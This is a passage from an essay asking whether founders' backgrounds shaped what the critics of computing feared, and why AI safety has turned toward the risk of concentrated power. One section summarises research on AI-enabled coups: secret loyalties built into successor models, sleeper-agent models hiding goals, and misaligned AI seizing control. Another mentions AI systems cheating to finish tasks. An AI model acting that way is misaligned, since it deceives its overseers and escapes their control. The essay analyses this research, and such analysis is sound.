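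Her work is now used in university teaching. *Beyond case studies* (Rabb and Ozkan, 2024) describes a course at Tufts University that used it to teach data science students about surveillance. Rabb and Ozkan argue that well-known critics of data systems noticed the harms because of their training in social theory or their lived experience, and they mention that Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, had taken part in Occupy Wall Street. This repeats the founder claim, but as praise for the critics. These examples are selected on the outcome, because Rabb and Ozkan picked people famous for criticizing data systems and did not look at people with similar backgrounds who had noticed nothing. Their own course suggests that background matters less than they think. They report that all the students could analyze the harms of a surveillance system after one semester, though students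 writing for a grade have a reason to write what their teachers hope to read.

### Checking voters in 2025

In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security rebuilt SAVE, a system that government offices had long used to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. Officials used to need an immigration number to search it, so they couldn't look up most people born in the United States. The new version accepts Social Security numbers, draws on Social Security records and lets a state upload a whole list of voters at once.

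Texas ran its list of more than 18 million registered voters through the system. In October the state announced that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens." It sent their names to the counties, which were to ask them for proof of citizenship. Voters who did not answer within 30 days would lose their registration. The 2,724 very likely included some noncitizens, who had no right to be registered. But officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, said that about a quarter of the voters flagged there had already shown proof of citizenship when they registered at a driver's license office.

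One county may not be typical, but if the share were the same across the state, 681 of the 2,724 people flagged would be citizens, and the system would have been wrong about roughly one voter in 26,000. A match that accurate can still be wrong about a quarter of the people it flags, because there are so few real cases to find.

This is mass dataveillance in Clarke's sense, since Texas checked everyone without suspecting anyone in particular. It is also an assemblage, because it combines data that Social Security staff collected to pay pensions with data that immigration officials collected to decide who could stay. Officials now use both to help decide who can vote, though no one has built a national data center. The HEW committee had opposed using the Social Security number as a universal identifier partly because it would make such links easier. In September 2025 the League of Women Voters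 and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued over the new uses of the data, relying in part on the Privacy Act of 1974.

Foucault's concept doesn't fit well, because most Texans didn't know anyone was checking them. It would fit better if naturalized citizens heard about the letters and decided not to register, but we can't tell from the Texas figures whether anyone did. Capture plays a small part. The Social Security Administration often learns that people have naturalized only if they report it, so it may still list them as noncitizens years later. To keep their records correct, naturalized citizens have to do something that citizens born in Texas don't.

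The errors therefore fall mostly on naturalized citizens, who also do most of the work of correcting them. Before sending the letters, officials could have checked the list against the state's own driver's license files and found the voters in Travis County who had already shown their papers. The check would have taken officials some time. Without it, voters had to spend their own time answering the letters, and a voter who was away for a month could lose her registration.

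## Who the founders were, and what people like them feared

Roger Clarke, who coined the term "dataveillance", worked in computing, while Michel Foucault was a philosopher who campaigned for prisoners. The founders of the other traditions were just as varied. Norbert Wiener earned a doctorate at 18, and Harry Braverman trained as a coppersmith. If background explains what people fear about computers, these men should have something in common that the early AI safety writers lack.

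### Ten founders side by side

| Founder | Training and employers | Politics | Formative experience | Demographic position | Danger he put first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Mathematics; MIT | Against both Marxist and free-market dogma | War research, Hiroshima | American, Jewish family | Armies and employers with automatic machines |
| Weizenbaum | Mathematics; General Electric, MIT | Antiwar left | Flight from Nazi Germany, Vietnam War | German-born Jewish refugee | Institutions that hand judgment to computers |
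| Marcuse | Literature and philosophy; US government, universities | Marxist | German revolution of 1918, exile | German-born Jewish refugee | Domination through technology as a whole |
| Braverman | Metal trades; factories, publishers | Socialist | Years on the shop floor | American, Jewish working-class family | Managers who take knowledge from workers |
| Noble | History; MIT, York University in Toronto | Radical left | Studying MIT while working there | American | Managers and generals who choose the machines |
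| Nygaard | Mathematics; Norwegian defense research, Norwegian Computing Center | Liberal, later Labour | Military simulation, then work with unions | Norwegian | Employers who reorganize work by computer |
| Foucault | Philosophy and psychology; Collège de France | Briefly Communist, then independent left | Campaign for prisoners | French, surgeon's son, gay | Discipline of people who may be watched |
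| Rule | Sociology; State University of New York | Democratic left | Research inside record offices | American | The growing reach of personal files |
| Gandy | Communication; Howard University, University of Pennsylvania | Left, critic of racial inequality | Research on corporate influence over news | Black American | Sorting people by what they are worth |
| Clarke | Information systems; Australian National University, consulting | Civil libertarian | Fight against a national identity card | Australian | Mass monitoring through records |

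All ten were men, and all but Braverman held university or research posts. Three had studied mathematics, and Clarke worked with computer systems. In these respects they resemble the early AI safety writers. Nick Bostrom is also a male academic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who taught himself and never went to college, had a less conventional education than most of the men in the table.

The clearest differences are in politics and employment. Eight of the ten were on the left. Wiener was harder to place because, according to The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener*, he thought Marxism destroyed human values as surely as free-market capitalism did. None of the ten worked for a computer manufacturer when he published his main warning. By contrast, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, of whom three worked at Google and one at OpenAI, which were among the organizations most likely to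 own powerful AI.

A table of people known for fearing power can't establish that left-wing politics explains their fear, though it may look that way, because the table is another case of selection on the outcome. It leaves out socialists who were enthusiastic about computers, such as Stafford Beer, the designer of Cybersyn.

David Noble distrusted powerful institutions before two of them dismissed him, so a biographer would be wrong to trace his views to that treatment. The Society for the History of Technology notes that the historian Thomas Hughes was already praising his argument that corporations controlled technology in 1979, and that Noble began studying MIT's part in machine-tool automation while he taught there. MIT dismissed him because he was "too radical," according to a remark by Noam Chomsky in the Institute for Social Ecology's *A Tribute to David Noble* (2011). The Smithsonian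 Institution later dismissed him as curator of a technology collection before the public could see it. His views may well have led to both dismissals.

### Wiener and von Neumann

Comparing pairs of people who started out alike and ended up disagreeing avoids part of this problem. In 1980 Steve Heims published a double biography of Wiener and John von Neumann, whose theory of games Dubarle had used to describe a governing machine.

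Wiener and von Neumann were both prodigies from Jewish families. Wiener's father, a Harvard professor, taught him at home and raged at his mistakes, and Wiener finished college at 14. Von Neumann was the son of a rich Budapest financier. Blair (1957) reports in *Passing of a Great Mind*, an obituary in *Life*, that at six von Neumann could divide one eight-digit number by another in his head. Both men moved easily between pure and applied mathematics and did research for the American military during the Second World War.

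After the war, Wiener and von Neumann took opposite positions on such work. Wiener refused to send his paper to the missile engineer, who, according to Triclot, worked for Boeing. Von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had nuclear weapons. In 1950 he was still saying, "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not 1 o'clock?" He helped with the calculations for the hydrogen bomb, led the studies that revived the long-range missile program, and joined the Atomic Energy Commission.

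Like Wiener, von Neumann was a child prodigy from a Jewish family who trained in mathematics and did war research, but he did not refuse. These traits were therefore not enough, even in combination, to cause Wiener's refusal.

It leaves other traits open. Wiener grew up in the United States. Von Neumann was a teenager when Communists briefly ruled Hungary in 1919, and Blair notes that he left for Germany in 1926, when a right-wing government had been repressing Jews. He settled at Princeton before Hitler took power. Someone who had seen both Communist rule and a right-wing government that repressed Jews might reasonably want the United States to be heavily armed.

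Their war work also turned out differently. Wiener designed a gun-control system with the engineer Julian Bigelow, but the army chose a simpler one from Bell Laboratories, and Wiener's never saw combat. Von Neumann worked on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a bomb's core until it detonates, and Blair credits him with speeding up the atomic bomb by at least a year. Success may have made him think better of military research, though some of his colleagues at Los Alamos regretted helping to build the same bomb.

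Von Neumann took government money after the war and Wiener didn't. Whether to take it was a large part of what they disagreed about, so this difference can't be the original cause of the dispute. It could have deepened the dispute later, since a man who spends his days with air force officers hears their worries more than other people's.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Heims had exaggerated the contrast between von Neumann and Wiener, casting von Neumann as an evil genius and Wiener as a good one. In 1946 von Neumann wrote Wiener a long, friendly letter about the brain, and Wiener recommended Bigelow as chief engineer for von Neumann's computer.

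Von Neumann was also afraid of technology. The Nation's *The World John von Neumann Built* reports that he came home from Los Alamos in the spring of 1945 and told his wife that he and his colleagues were creating "a monster." He became even more agitated when he turned to the computers of the future, fearing disaster if people could not keep pace with what they made. Ten years later he published an essay in *Fortune* called "Can We Survive Technology?" His friend Stanisław Ulam remembered him saying that ever faster technical progress seemed to be approaching a "singularity," after which human life could not continue as before.

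He feared the consequences of his work and did it anyway. He told his wife it would be unethical for scientists not to do what they knew was feasible, however terrible the result. The two men disagreed more clearly about whom a scientist should serve than about whether machines were dangerous. They are therefore less useful for testing the claim about founders' influence, which is about the dangers people emphasize.

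### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had attacked Weizenbaum four years earlier, reviewed Heims's book. McCarthy (1980) objected that Heims treated Wiener's and von Neumann's family backgrounds, early work and personal lives as "precursors" of their postwar positions, and often assumed what he had set out to prove.

This is a good objection. A biographer who knows how a life turned out can nearly always find a childhood episode that seems to explain it. Wiener's harsh father could explain an obedient son as easily as a rebel. McCarthy was not always so careful about other people, since he had traced Weizenbaum's views to the new left. But his own childhood illustrates his point well.

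Nilsson (2012) reports in *John McCarthy* that McCarthy's father, an Irish Catholic immigrant, worked as a carpenter, fisherman and union organizer. His mother, a Jewish immigrant from Lithuania, wrote for a Communist newspaper. Both were active members of the Communist Party in the 1930s. Stanford University's *John McCarthy* adds that his father became business manager of the *Daily Worker*, the party's national paper. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), McCarthy described his parents' "radical associations" and then added that they were Communists. Through those associations he got a Russian popular science book, which helped interest him in science.

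McCarthy even joined a party cell in 1949, around the time he started at Princeton. It had two other members, a cleaning woman and a gardener, and he soon quit. With this background, he might well have seemed the early AI researcher most likely to warn that computers served bosses and generals.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum had much in common. They were born four years apart, and both studied mathematics and served in the US Army. McCarthy proposed time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once, and Weizenbaum's program ELIZA ran on a time-sharing system at MIT. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid for much of the research around them.

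Yet McCarthy built a large laboratory at Stanford on ARPA contracts and defended military-funded research. Weizenbaum, by contrast, called MIT "essentially a branch of the Defense Department," his daughter Miriam recalls in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. A radical upbringing, mathematical training, an immigrant family with Jewish roots, a career in early AI and military funding are therefore not enough to make someone see power as the main danger of computing.

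McCarthy did care about the abuse of power. He learned Russian, made friends with Soviet computer scientists, and became aware of their government's human rights violations when he visited them. He then campaigned for the rights of computer professionals. According to Stanford's account, the visits and his second wife, Vera Watson, a daughter of Russian missionaries in China, moved him to the right until he was a conservative Republican. He blamed Communism for the abuses he had seen and didn't think computers were the problem.

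McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, didn't put the danger of autonomous machines first either. Nilsson writes that McCarthy expected AI to need many more discoveries before it matched people. He thought designers who wanted to keep a program from acting unethically would have to give it an attitude about ethics, but he treated this as one of several philosophical problems in robot design. In later years he mostly argued with environmentalists about nuclear energy and population, so he saw more danger in opposition to technology than in the technology itself.

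Later politics is still a possible explanation of the difference between the two men, but it doesn't explain much. Saying that Weizenbaum feared the Pentagon's computers because he was a critic of the Pentagon mostly restates his view. Knowing why he became a critic would help more.

### Did exile make the difference?

Weizenbaum's flight from Germany may help explain why he saw computing danger as a question of power. Smithsonian magazine quotes his daughter Miriam as saying of his concerns, "It's not just technology; it's the abuse of power." She thinks growing up in Europe between the wars shaped this outlook. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023), in *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*, describes inviting him to speak at Humboldt University in East Berlin in 1979. Weizenbaum said the invitation would be a satisfaction because, as a Jewish boy in Berlin, he had always had to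 sneak past the building.

These are memories from a daughter and a friend, but they fit what Weizenbaum said about German academics under Hitler. Yet he left Germany in the 1930s and spent part of the 1950s automating banks without any of these worries, so exile alone didn't make him a critic. The Vietnam War may have changed what that earlier experience meant to him.

Considering the two matched pairs together helps in judging whether exile matters. Neither pair is enough on its own, because in each pair one man had left Europe and the other had not.

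| | Opposed military research after the war | Took part in it or defended it |
|---|---|---|
| Left Europe for the United States | Weizenbaum | von Neumann |
| Grew up in the United States | Wiener | McCarthy |

Each side included men who had left Europe and men who had not. In this small group, knowing that a man had left Europe would not help anyone guess which side he took.

A formative experience may explain why someone cares intensely about power without explaining whose power he will fear. Weizenbaum and von Neumann also had different experiences, since Weizenbaum was a schoolboy when his family fled, while von Neumann was a famous mathematician with a job offer from Princeton. Von Neumann could reasonably conclude from the catastrophe that free countries need better weapons than tyrants have, and Weizenbaum could as reasonably conclude that scientists must not go on working quietly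 for whoever pays them.

### An explosion of intelligence

I. J. Good was a third mathematician Heims could have included. The son of Jewish immigrants in London, he earned a doctorate at Cambridge and broke German codes with Alan Turing during the war. His 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" contains one of the earliest clear statements of an argument that Yudkowsky and Bostrom later made famous.

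Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor, and each new machine works twice as fast as the last. If every design takes the same amount of work, the second machine takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole series takes no more than four years. But if each design takes twice as much work as the one before, every step takes two years and there is no explosion. People still disagree about which case is closer to the truth. Good's argument shows that an explosion is possible, but not how fast it would be.

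Good was mostly hopeful in 1965. He opened his article by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Much of later AI safety research was about how to meet that condition, but Good said little about it. According to the writer James Barrat, Good had changed his mind by 1998 and thought "survival" in his opening claim should read "extinction."

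Wiener, von Neumann and Good had very similar training, yet each stressed something different. Yudkowsky and Bostrom's backgrounds may have contributed something, but the argument was already available when they began writing about AI. Good, a mathematician with little else in common with them, had worked it out in an article published long before.

### Accidents and a missile shield

Other technical people feared that computers would fail. In August 1985 Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI and no relation to von Neumann, began editing the RISKS Forum, an online digest for the Association for Computing Machinery. Readers sent in reports of things that had gone wrong with computers, from billing errors to plane crashes.

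The Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, is one of the best-known cases from those years. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons, the software could miss part of the correction. The machine then fired a very powerful beam without the equipment that should have spread it out. Earlier models had physical safety devices that would have stopped this, but the Therac-25's designers relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several died.

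Nobody used the machine to control the patients, so this isn't a power danger. It is closer to an autonomy danger, because people didn't correct the machine in time. But the software had a programming error and wasn't pursuing a wrong goal, so accidents of this kind need their own category. The digest also published reports on privacy and electronic voting, so its readers did not ignore power.

David Parnas, one of the most respected software engineers of his time, feared failure on a far larger scale. In 1985 he joined a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The job paid $1,000 a day, but he resigned within weeks and explained why in a series of short essays.

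Parnas argued that nobody could trust the shield's software. Its programmers would have to guess what Soviet missiles and decoys would look like. The computers would have to work together while an enemy was destroying some of them. Nobody could test the system realistically without a nuclear war. Ordinary large programs become reliable after people have used them and fixed the errors they find, but an attack would be over before anyone could fix anything.

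Testing parts of the range wouldn't be enough either. If a bridge holds ten tons and twenty tons, an engineer can be fairly sure that it holds fifteen. But a program that tracks 100 missiles and 300 missiles correctly may still fail at 256 because it uses a counter that resets at that number. Small causes in software can have very large effects, so engineers can't safely assume that a program works for the values between those they tested.

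The rest of the panel disagreed. In their report that December, they said the software was feasible if designers let the parts of the system work fairly independently, so that one failure would not spread and tests of a few parts would show how the whole would behave. This was a serious answer to the problem of size, but a decoy that fools one station may fool every station running the same program.

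Parnas had advised the US Navy for years and said he had no objection to defense work. He thought the shield would not work, and that people who believed in it would take risks they would otherwise avoid. He wasn't worried that it would give Reagan too much power.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) took up the same cause. The group grew out of discussions in the early 1980s at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where Severo Ornstein and Laura Gould were among the organizers. Fuchs-Kittowski credits Weizenbaum and the AI researcher Terry Winograd with founding it. In its first years CPSR campaigned mainly against the missile shield and warned that a computer error might start a nuclear war. Many members plainly disliked Reagan's arms policy, but they emphasized the argument they were best qualified to defend as computer professionals.

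### Training or demographic position?

Adding von Neumann, McCarthy, Good, Neumann and Parnas to the ten founders makes fifteen people. Nine of them had trained or worked mainly in mathematics or computing:

| Danger put first | People with technical backgrounds |
|---|---|
| People using machines or records to control others | Wiener, Weizenbaum, Nygaard, Clarke |
| Runaway machine intelligence | Good |
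| Unreliable systems | Neumann, Parnas |
| Technology outrunning human institutions | von Neumann |
| None of these | McCarthy |

The other six, who were philosophers, social scientists, a historian and a metalworker, all worried first about control over people. Training does seem to predict something about what people feared, since nearly all of those who feared that the machine itself would go wrong knew machines well. Parnas could explain why a counter might fail at 256, but a sociologist reading credit files would probably never think of that.

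The pattern is weaker than it looks, because the six came from traditions chosen for their interest in power. Bostrom, who was mainly a philosopher, and Samuel Butler, a novelist who had studied classics, both worried most about runaway machines. Technical training may make it easier to imagine how a machine fails, but people can get the idea elsewhere, and four of the nine technical people had access to that idea and still worried more about power.

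Demographic position predicts almost nothing in this group, mainly because it hardly varies. All fifteen founders were men and fourteen were white, so it is hard to tell from them whether demographic position matters. Where it does vary, the results are mixed. At least seven of the fifteen, including Marcuse, von Neumann, McCarthy and Good, came from wholly or partly Jewish families, but those four agreed about very little. Oscar Gandy, the only Black founder, wrote more directly than most of the others about how organizations sort people into groups and treat some of them worse. That fits the founder claim, but it is only one case.

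Among these fifteen people, training is therefore a better predictor than demographic position of which dangers they emphasized. But we can't tell from them whether founders who were mostly women, or mostly people the police often stop, would have had the same fears.

The work people were doing may matter more than either. Parnas had been reading plans for a missile shield, Nygaard had been talking to metalworkers, and Rule had been visiting record offices. The effect of work is hard to isolate because people also choose it, but CPSR is a clearer case because the group changed its emphasis within a few years. In 1990 it helped lead a campaign against Lotus MarketPlace, a set of disks that would have let small businesses look up the addresses and likely incomes of about 120 million Americans. About 30,000 people asked the companies to remove their names, and Lotus canceled the product in January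 1991. CPSR's Washington office later gave rise to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which joined the 2025 lawsuit over federal voter checks. Some people probably joined CPSR for the new cause, but the members who stayed had the same degrees as before. Their circumstances had changed, because the Cold War was ending and companies had started to put personal files on disks that anyone could buy.

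## AI safety's growing attention to power

AI safety, like Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, is now old enough to compare with its own past. If its founders had permanently set its emphasis, the field would probably still give power about as little attention as it did in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left power out.

### How LessWrong read Wiener

In 2013 a contributor to LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky founded, studied Norbert Wiener's predictions as part of a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. The project was about whether people can know in advance what to do about AI. The contributor's first post on Wiener consists mostly of quotations from Wiener's 1960 article. The contributor paired them with Yudkowsky's essays on wishes that go wrong and on building a friendly AI, and remarked on how strongly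 the two overlap.

Wiener's example of a machine that wins a war game on points but loses the country could have come from one of Yudkowsky's essays. But Wiener's 1960 article barely discusses who owns the machines, so readers who start there see the part of his thinking that most resembles Yudkowsky's.

The second post, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, calls Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment naive. It borrows an example from Yudkowsky in which a hot dog takes two units of labor and a bun takes one, so 30 units make ten of each. If a machine halves the labor in a hot dog, some workers can move to baking buns. The same 30 units then make fifteen of each, and nobody has to lose a job for long. The post adds that American unemployment was about 6 percent when Wiener wrote and about 7 percent in later decades, far below the 20 percent of the Great Depression.

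This criticism of the forecast is fair, but the example doesn't show who gets the five extra hot dogs, the kind of question Wiener had raised with the union leader Walter Reuther. The post also quotes Wiener's line that the average person would have nothing left to sell, but leaves out his remark about power at the end of the same passage. The contributor took the line from someone else's article, though, and may not have seen how the passage ended.

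Someone working for Yudkowsky's institute found Yudkowsky's concerns in Wiener and passed over others, as we would expect if the founder claim were true. But two posts by one person can't show how the whole community read Wiener. MIRI had also asked for a study of forecasts, so any writer would have asked whether Wiener's had come true. One reader objected that Wiener meant machines able to do any ordinary person's job, which nobody had built, so his forecast had not yet failed. Another pointed out that a worker who loses a union job and finds one at Wal-Mart can still pay the rent but has fallen from the lower middle class.

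### A coup without soldiers

Twelve years later, people in the same community were writing about power at length. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* with Forethought, a small research institute that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. They argue that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and falls if enough of them refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could replace them all with systems that obey one person. Lewis Mumford had made much the same argument about automation in 1964.

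They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could get systems that are openly loyal to him. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. A company's chief executive could make the loyalty secret by ordering the AI systems that do the company's research to build it into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a takeover.

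Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the risk of a coup exists whether or not researchers solve misalignment. If researchers solve it, a plotter can align the machines with himself, and the danger then comes entirely from the power this gives him. If researchers fail without noticing, his coup may succeed for a while, until the machines take over from him.

All this concerns systems far more capable than those of 2025, so the evidence is mostly reasoning about what such systems would make possible. The concern about secret loyalties has some experimental support, because researchers have already trained "sleeper agents," models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Other parts are guesswork, such as the report's estimate that by 2030 one company could run between one and ten billion AI workers, each working five times as many hours as a person. That estimate assumes AI will get as much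 done with a given amount of computing power as the human brain does.

### How extreme is extreme?

The same year, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* called the problem one of the most pressing in the world. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do a lot of good, and many people enter AI safety through it. Hadshar wrote the profile, so it is not independent of the coup report, but it also covers a danger closer to systemic domination than to a plot. Governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, since such people work and pay taxes. That reason would disappear if AI companies came to provide most of a state's revenue, even if no official wished anyone harm.

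In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar put the same point in terms of bargaining power, arguing that everyone can now sell their labor and nobody can simply confiscate it. But once machines can do anything of economic value, on this view, most people will have nothing to withhold. This is very close to Wiener's line about the average person having nothing left to sell. The 2013 LessWrong post had treated that line as part of a failed forecast, while Hadshar used the same idea to explain how people could lose political power.

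Her concern is still narrower than that of the older traditions. She told 80,000 Hours that if AI stopped improving, she would not worry much about extreme concentration of power, only about a moderate kind that has happened before. The power held by Harry Braverman's managers and by the clerks who match voter lists is of this moderate kind. The new work therefore differs from the early field's in who does the harm, but it still favors harms that are enormous and perhaps permanent.

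Machine takeover also remains the standard of comparison for other risks. 80,000 Hours still ranks it first among the world's problems, and considers the objection that concentrated power might reduce other risks from AI. Suppose a machine takeover would destroy all the value of the future, while a dictatorship would destroy a tenth of it. If a race between companies carries a 30 percent chance of machine takeover, the expected loss is 30 percent of that value. A dictator who ended both the race and the danger would reduce the loss to 10 percent. The argument is weakest in assuming that he would end the danger. A plotter who replaces his soldiers with AI has to trust it, and an AI with a hidden purpose of its own would then control his army.

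### Reasons and social influences

The change puzzled Hutchinson (2026), who wrote about it in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, a post on the EA Forum, where effective altruists debate their priorities. She argued that extinction is an obvious priority for a longtermist because it is permanent, whereas the effects of most actions fade within years or centuries. A dictatorship, by contrast, often ends when the dictator dies, although she granted that advanced AI might let a ruler live indefinitely.

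She asked people what had changed, and they gave several reasons. Ten years earlier, it had seemed possible that AI would not understand human goals at all. Modern systems can usually work out what someone wants from a short, vague request, and when they misbehave, the motive is often easy to recognize, as when they cheat to finish a task. More people also work on alignment now, so one more person may add less.

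The speed of progress was another reason. AI has progressed at a pace that may give ambitious people enough time to plan how to seize it, but governments too little time to adapt their laws. If AI went from useless to superhuman in a few days, nobody would have time to plan, and if it took a century, laws could adapt. People also told Hutchinson that the US government had become less respectful of the separation of powers and more hostile to safety laws than they had expected.

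Hutchinson distinguished these reasons from influences that could cause the shift without justifying it. The turnover on OpenAI's board had drawn attention to the ambitions of people in the industry. American politics had become more divided, so protecting democracy felt urgent. The campaign for AI safety had also attracted many people who find tyranny easier to believe in than extinction, so members who want allies have an incentive to talk about tyranny, perhaps without realizing it. She suspected that she was partly following the community's mood herself.

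The reasons and the influences overlap. The board dispute, for example, was also evidence of how people behave when control of an AI company is at stake. Hutchinson's point was that it could affect people more than it should, even if they could have expected what it showed. Hutchinson's conversations don't settle how much of the shift came from reasons and how much from influences. One way to separate them would be to look at people who still think alignment is extremely hard. If their attention shifted toward power as much as everyone else's, progress on alignment cannot explain their shift.

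The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism and works at Forethought, rejected her framing of the puzzle. He replied that in most cases where AI takes control from humanity, the human species survives, because keeping some people alive would take almost none of the machines' resources. On this view, AI safety is about who guides the future, and a human dictator and a misaligned machine pose versions of the same problem. He estimated a less than 1 percent chance of an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50 percent chance of one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilization. He didn't show how he arrived at these numbers, and another commenter thought there were compelling arguments that losing control would most likely mean extinction.

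Tobias Häberli agreed that priorities had shifted in the previous two years, but he remembered more discussion of hopeful long-term futures a decade earlier and thought the intense focus on extinction had come later. If he is right, the community has changed its emphasis more than once. Hutchinson had not noticed the earlier change.

### Sixteen people and a ranking

MacAskill also reported a survey he had run that February at the Existential Security Summit. Sixteen people ranked nine areas of work. They put AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. Biological risks, long a priority for people worried about extinction, came fifth. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and that those who chose to answer may not have been typical.

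The question matters as much as the sample when interpreting the answers. MacAskill asked respondents where they would send one very capable person who could work on anything, not which danger is greater. Suppose the good an extra person does is proportional to a problem's importance divided by the number of people already working on it. If 1,000 people work on misalignment and 50 on concentration of power, a respondent could think misalignment ten times as important and still send the next person to work on power.

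That example is plausible. In the same comment, MacAskill estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labor into AI safety as into work on the risk of extreme concentration of human power. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on that risk, and it advised most readers to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly. So the survey is some evidence that a few well-connected people want the field to change, but the money and labor had mostly not shifted by May 2026.

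### Did anyone change their mind?

A field's emphasis can change even if none of its members change their minds. Suppose 10 of a field's 100 members put power first, and then 300 more people join, of whom 120 put power first. The share has risen from 10 percent to almost a third, though the original members' views are the same. This is consistent with the belief that background determines what people fear, because the newcomers may have different backgrounds. It is harder to explain existing members' changes of emphasis that way, since their training and upbringing are the same as before.

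Tom Davidson is one of a few people who were already working in AI safety when they turned to the danger of concentrated power. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, introduces him as someone who had worked on how fast AI might take off and had more recently turned to coups. This shift in emphasis doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind. If AI can rapidly improve itself, the first company to build such a system may end up with capabilities nobody else has, so his earlier subject leads directly to his new one.

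For others the concern was not new. Finnveden had worked on how advanced AI might make a regime permanent before he helped write the coup report, and MacAskill had discussed the danger of one set of values becoming permanent in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Hutchinson, by contrast, said she had shifted somewhat toward this concern, and she worried that she was doing so for bad reasons. Ben Millwood commented under her post that he had started with extinction and added other dangers as he thought in more detail about how things could go wrong. He had assumed the community had done the same, but he admitted that it might not have.

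These accounts show that some insiders broadened their concerns, but not how much of the shift came from insiders, because they include no count of newcomers. Asking the same people to rank the same dangers every few years would measure the insiders' share much better than surveying whoever attends the next meeting.

Background is an alternative explanation to learning from evidence only if it excludes recent experiences. A defender of the founder claim might count the events of the 2020s as formative experiences, and so as part of these people's backgrounds, but that would remove the distinction between the two explanations.

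### What the papers are about

Forum posts and podcasts can change faster than research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics. One of them read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three risk labels from lists they had drawn up for the two fields. Some of the counts bear on power and autonomy:

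| List | Risk label | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Misidentified or misspecified goals and rewards | 145 |
| Safety | Instrumental goals, such as gathering resources | 120 |
| Safety | Political destabilization and AI-assisted coups | 20 |
| Ethics | Bias in automated decisions | 843 |
| Ethics | Corporate capture of regulation | 75 |
| Ethics | Algorithmic management and surveillance of workers | 22 |
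| Ethics | Deskilling and over-automation | 9 |

On the safety list, instrumental goals came up six times as often as coups and political destabilization together. But the ethics papers did not simply carry on the older traditions. Deskilling, Braverman's main subject, got nine labels in those papers, and bias got almost a hundred times as many. The influence of AI safety's founders can't explain why researchers in another field wrote so little about control over work.

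The safety figures are best treated as a starting point for measuring the turn toward power. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers in July 2025, three months after the coup report. Their list of safety organizations omits Forethought, and they warn that the papers they collected may not reflect shifts on forums such as LessWrong.

They also used a language model to rate how seriously each paper engaged with the other field. It put 95.4 percent in a category for papers that hardly engage. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. To check the model, the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves. Their scores matched the model's only moderately at first. Agreement rose after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their own scores, so the check was not fully independent. The finding that many papers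 never mention the other field needs less interpretation than the finer categories.

With so little contact between the fields, safety researchers probably did not get much of their new interest in power from ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller also found few personal connections through which it could have spread. They could reach 16.9 percent of ethics authors within five co-author links of a safety author, compared with 21.5 percent in a network of the same shape with randomly shuffled labels. The gap is real but not enormous, and about half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

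Where the two fields overlap, their researchers often disagree about remedies. Safety researchers tend to study openly released models as a source of misuse, which is a reason to keep dangerous ones closed. Some papers that try to join the two fields discuss who would then control the closed models and who could afford to use them. Forethought has a similar worry and recommends that companies share their most capable systems with several independent groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a 2019 paper by Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya that had already weighed this trade-off between malicious use and concentration of power.

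Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the wording of the two sets of papers year by year. It has grown more similar, mainly because safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper. Safety researchers may be taking up some of the subjects of ethics research. But many researchers now write with the same few language models, which could make their papers sound alike even if their subjects haven't changed.

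## Does the comparison show that founders decide what a field fears?

AI safety began to pay more attention to power while its founders were still writing, so their influence has limits. The older traditions can show how far it reached only if they support an argument with four premises:

1. The older traditions stressed power, and early AI safety stressed misalignment.
2. Their founders differed from AI safety's founders in ways that affect what people fear.
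3. Nothing else explains the difference in emphasis.
4. Whatever shaped the emphasis of the older traditions also shaped that of AI safety.

If all four are true, AI safety stressed misalignment because of who founded it.

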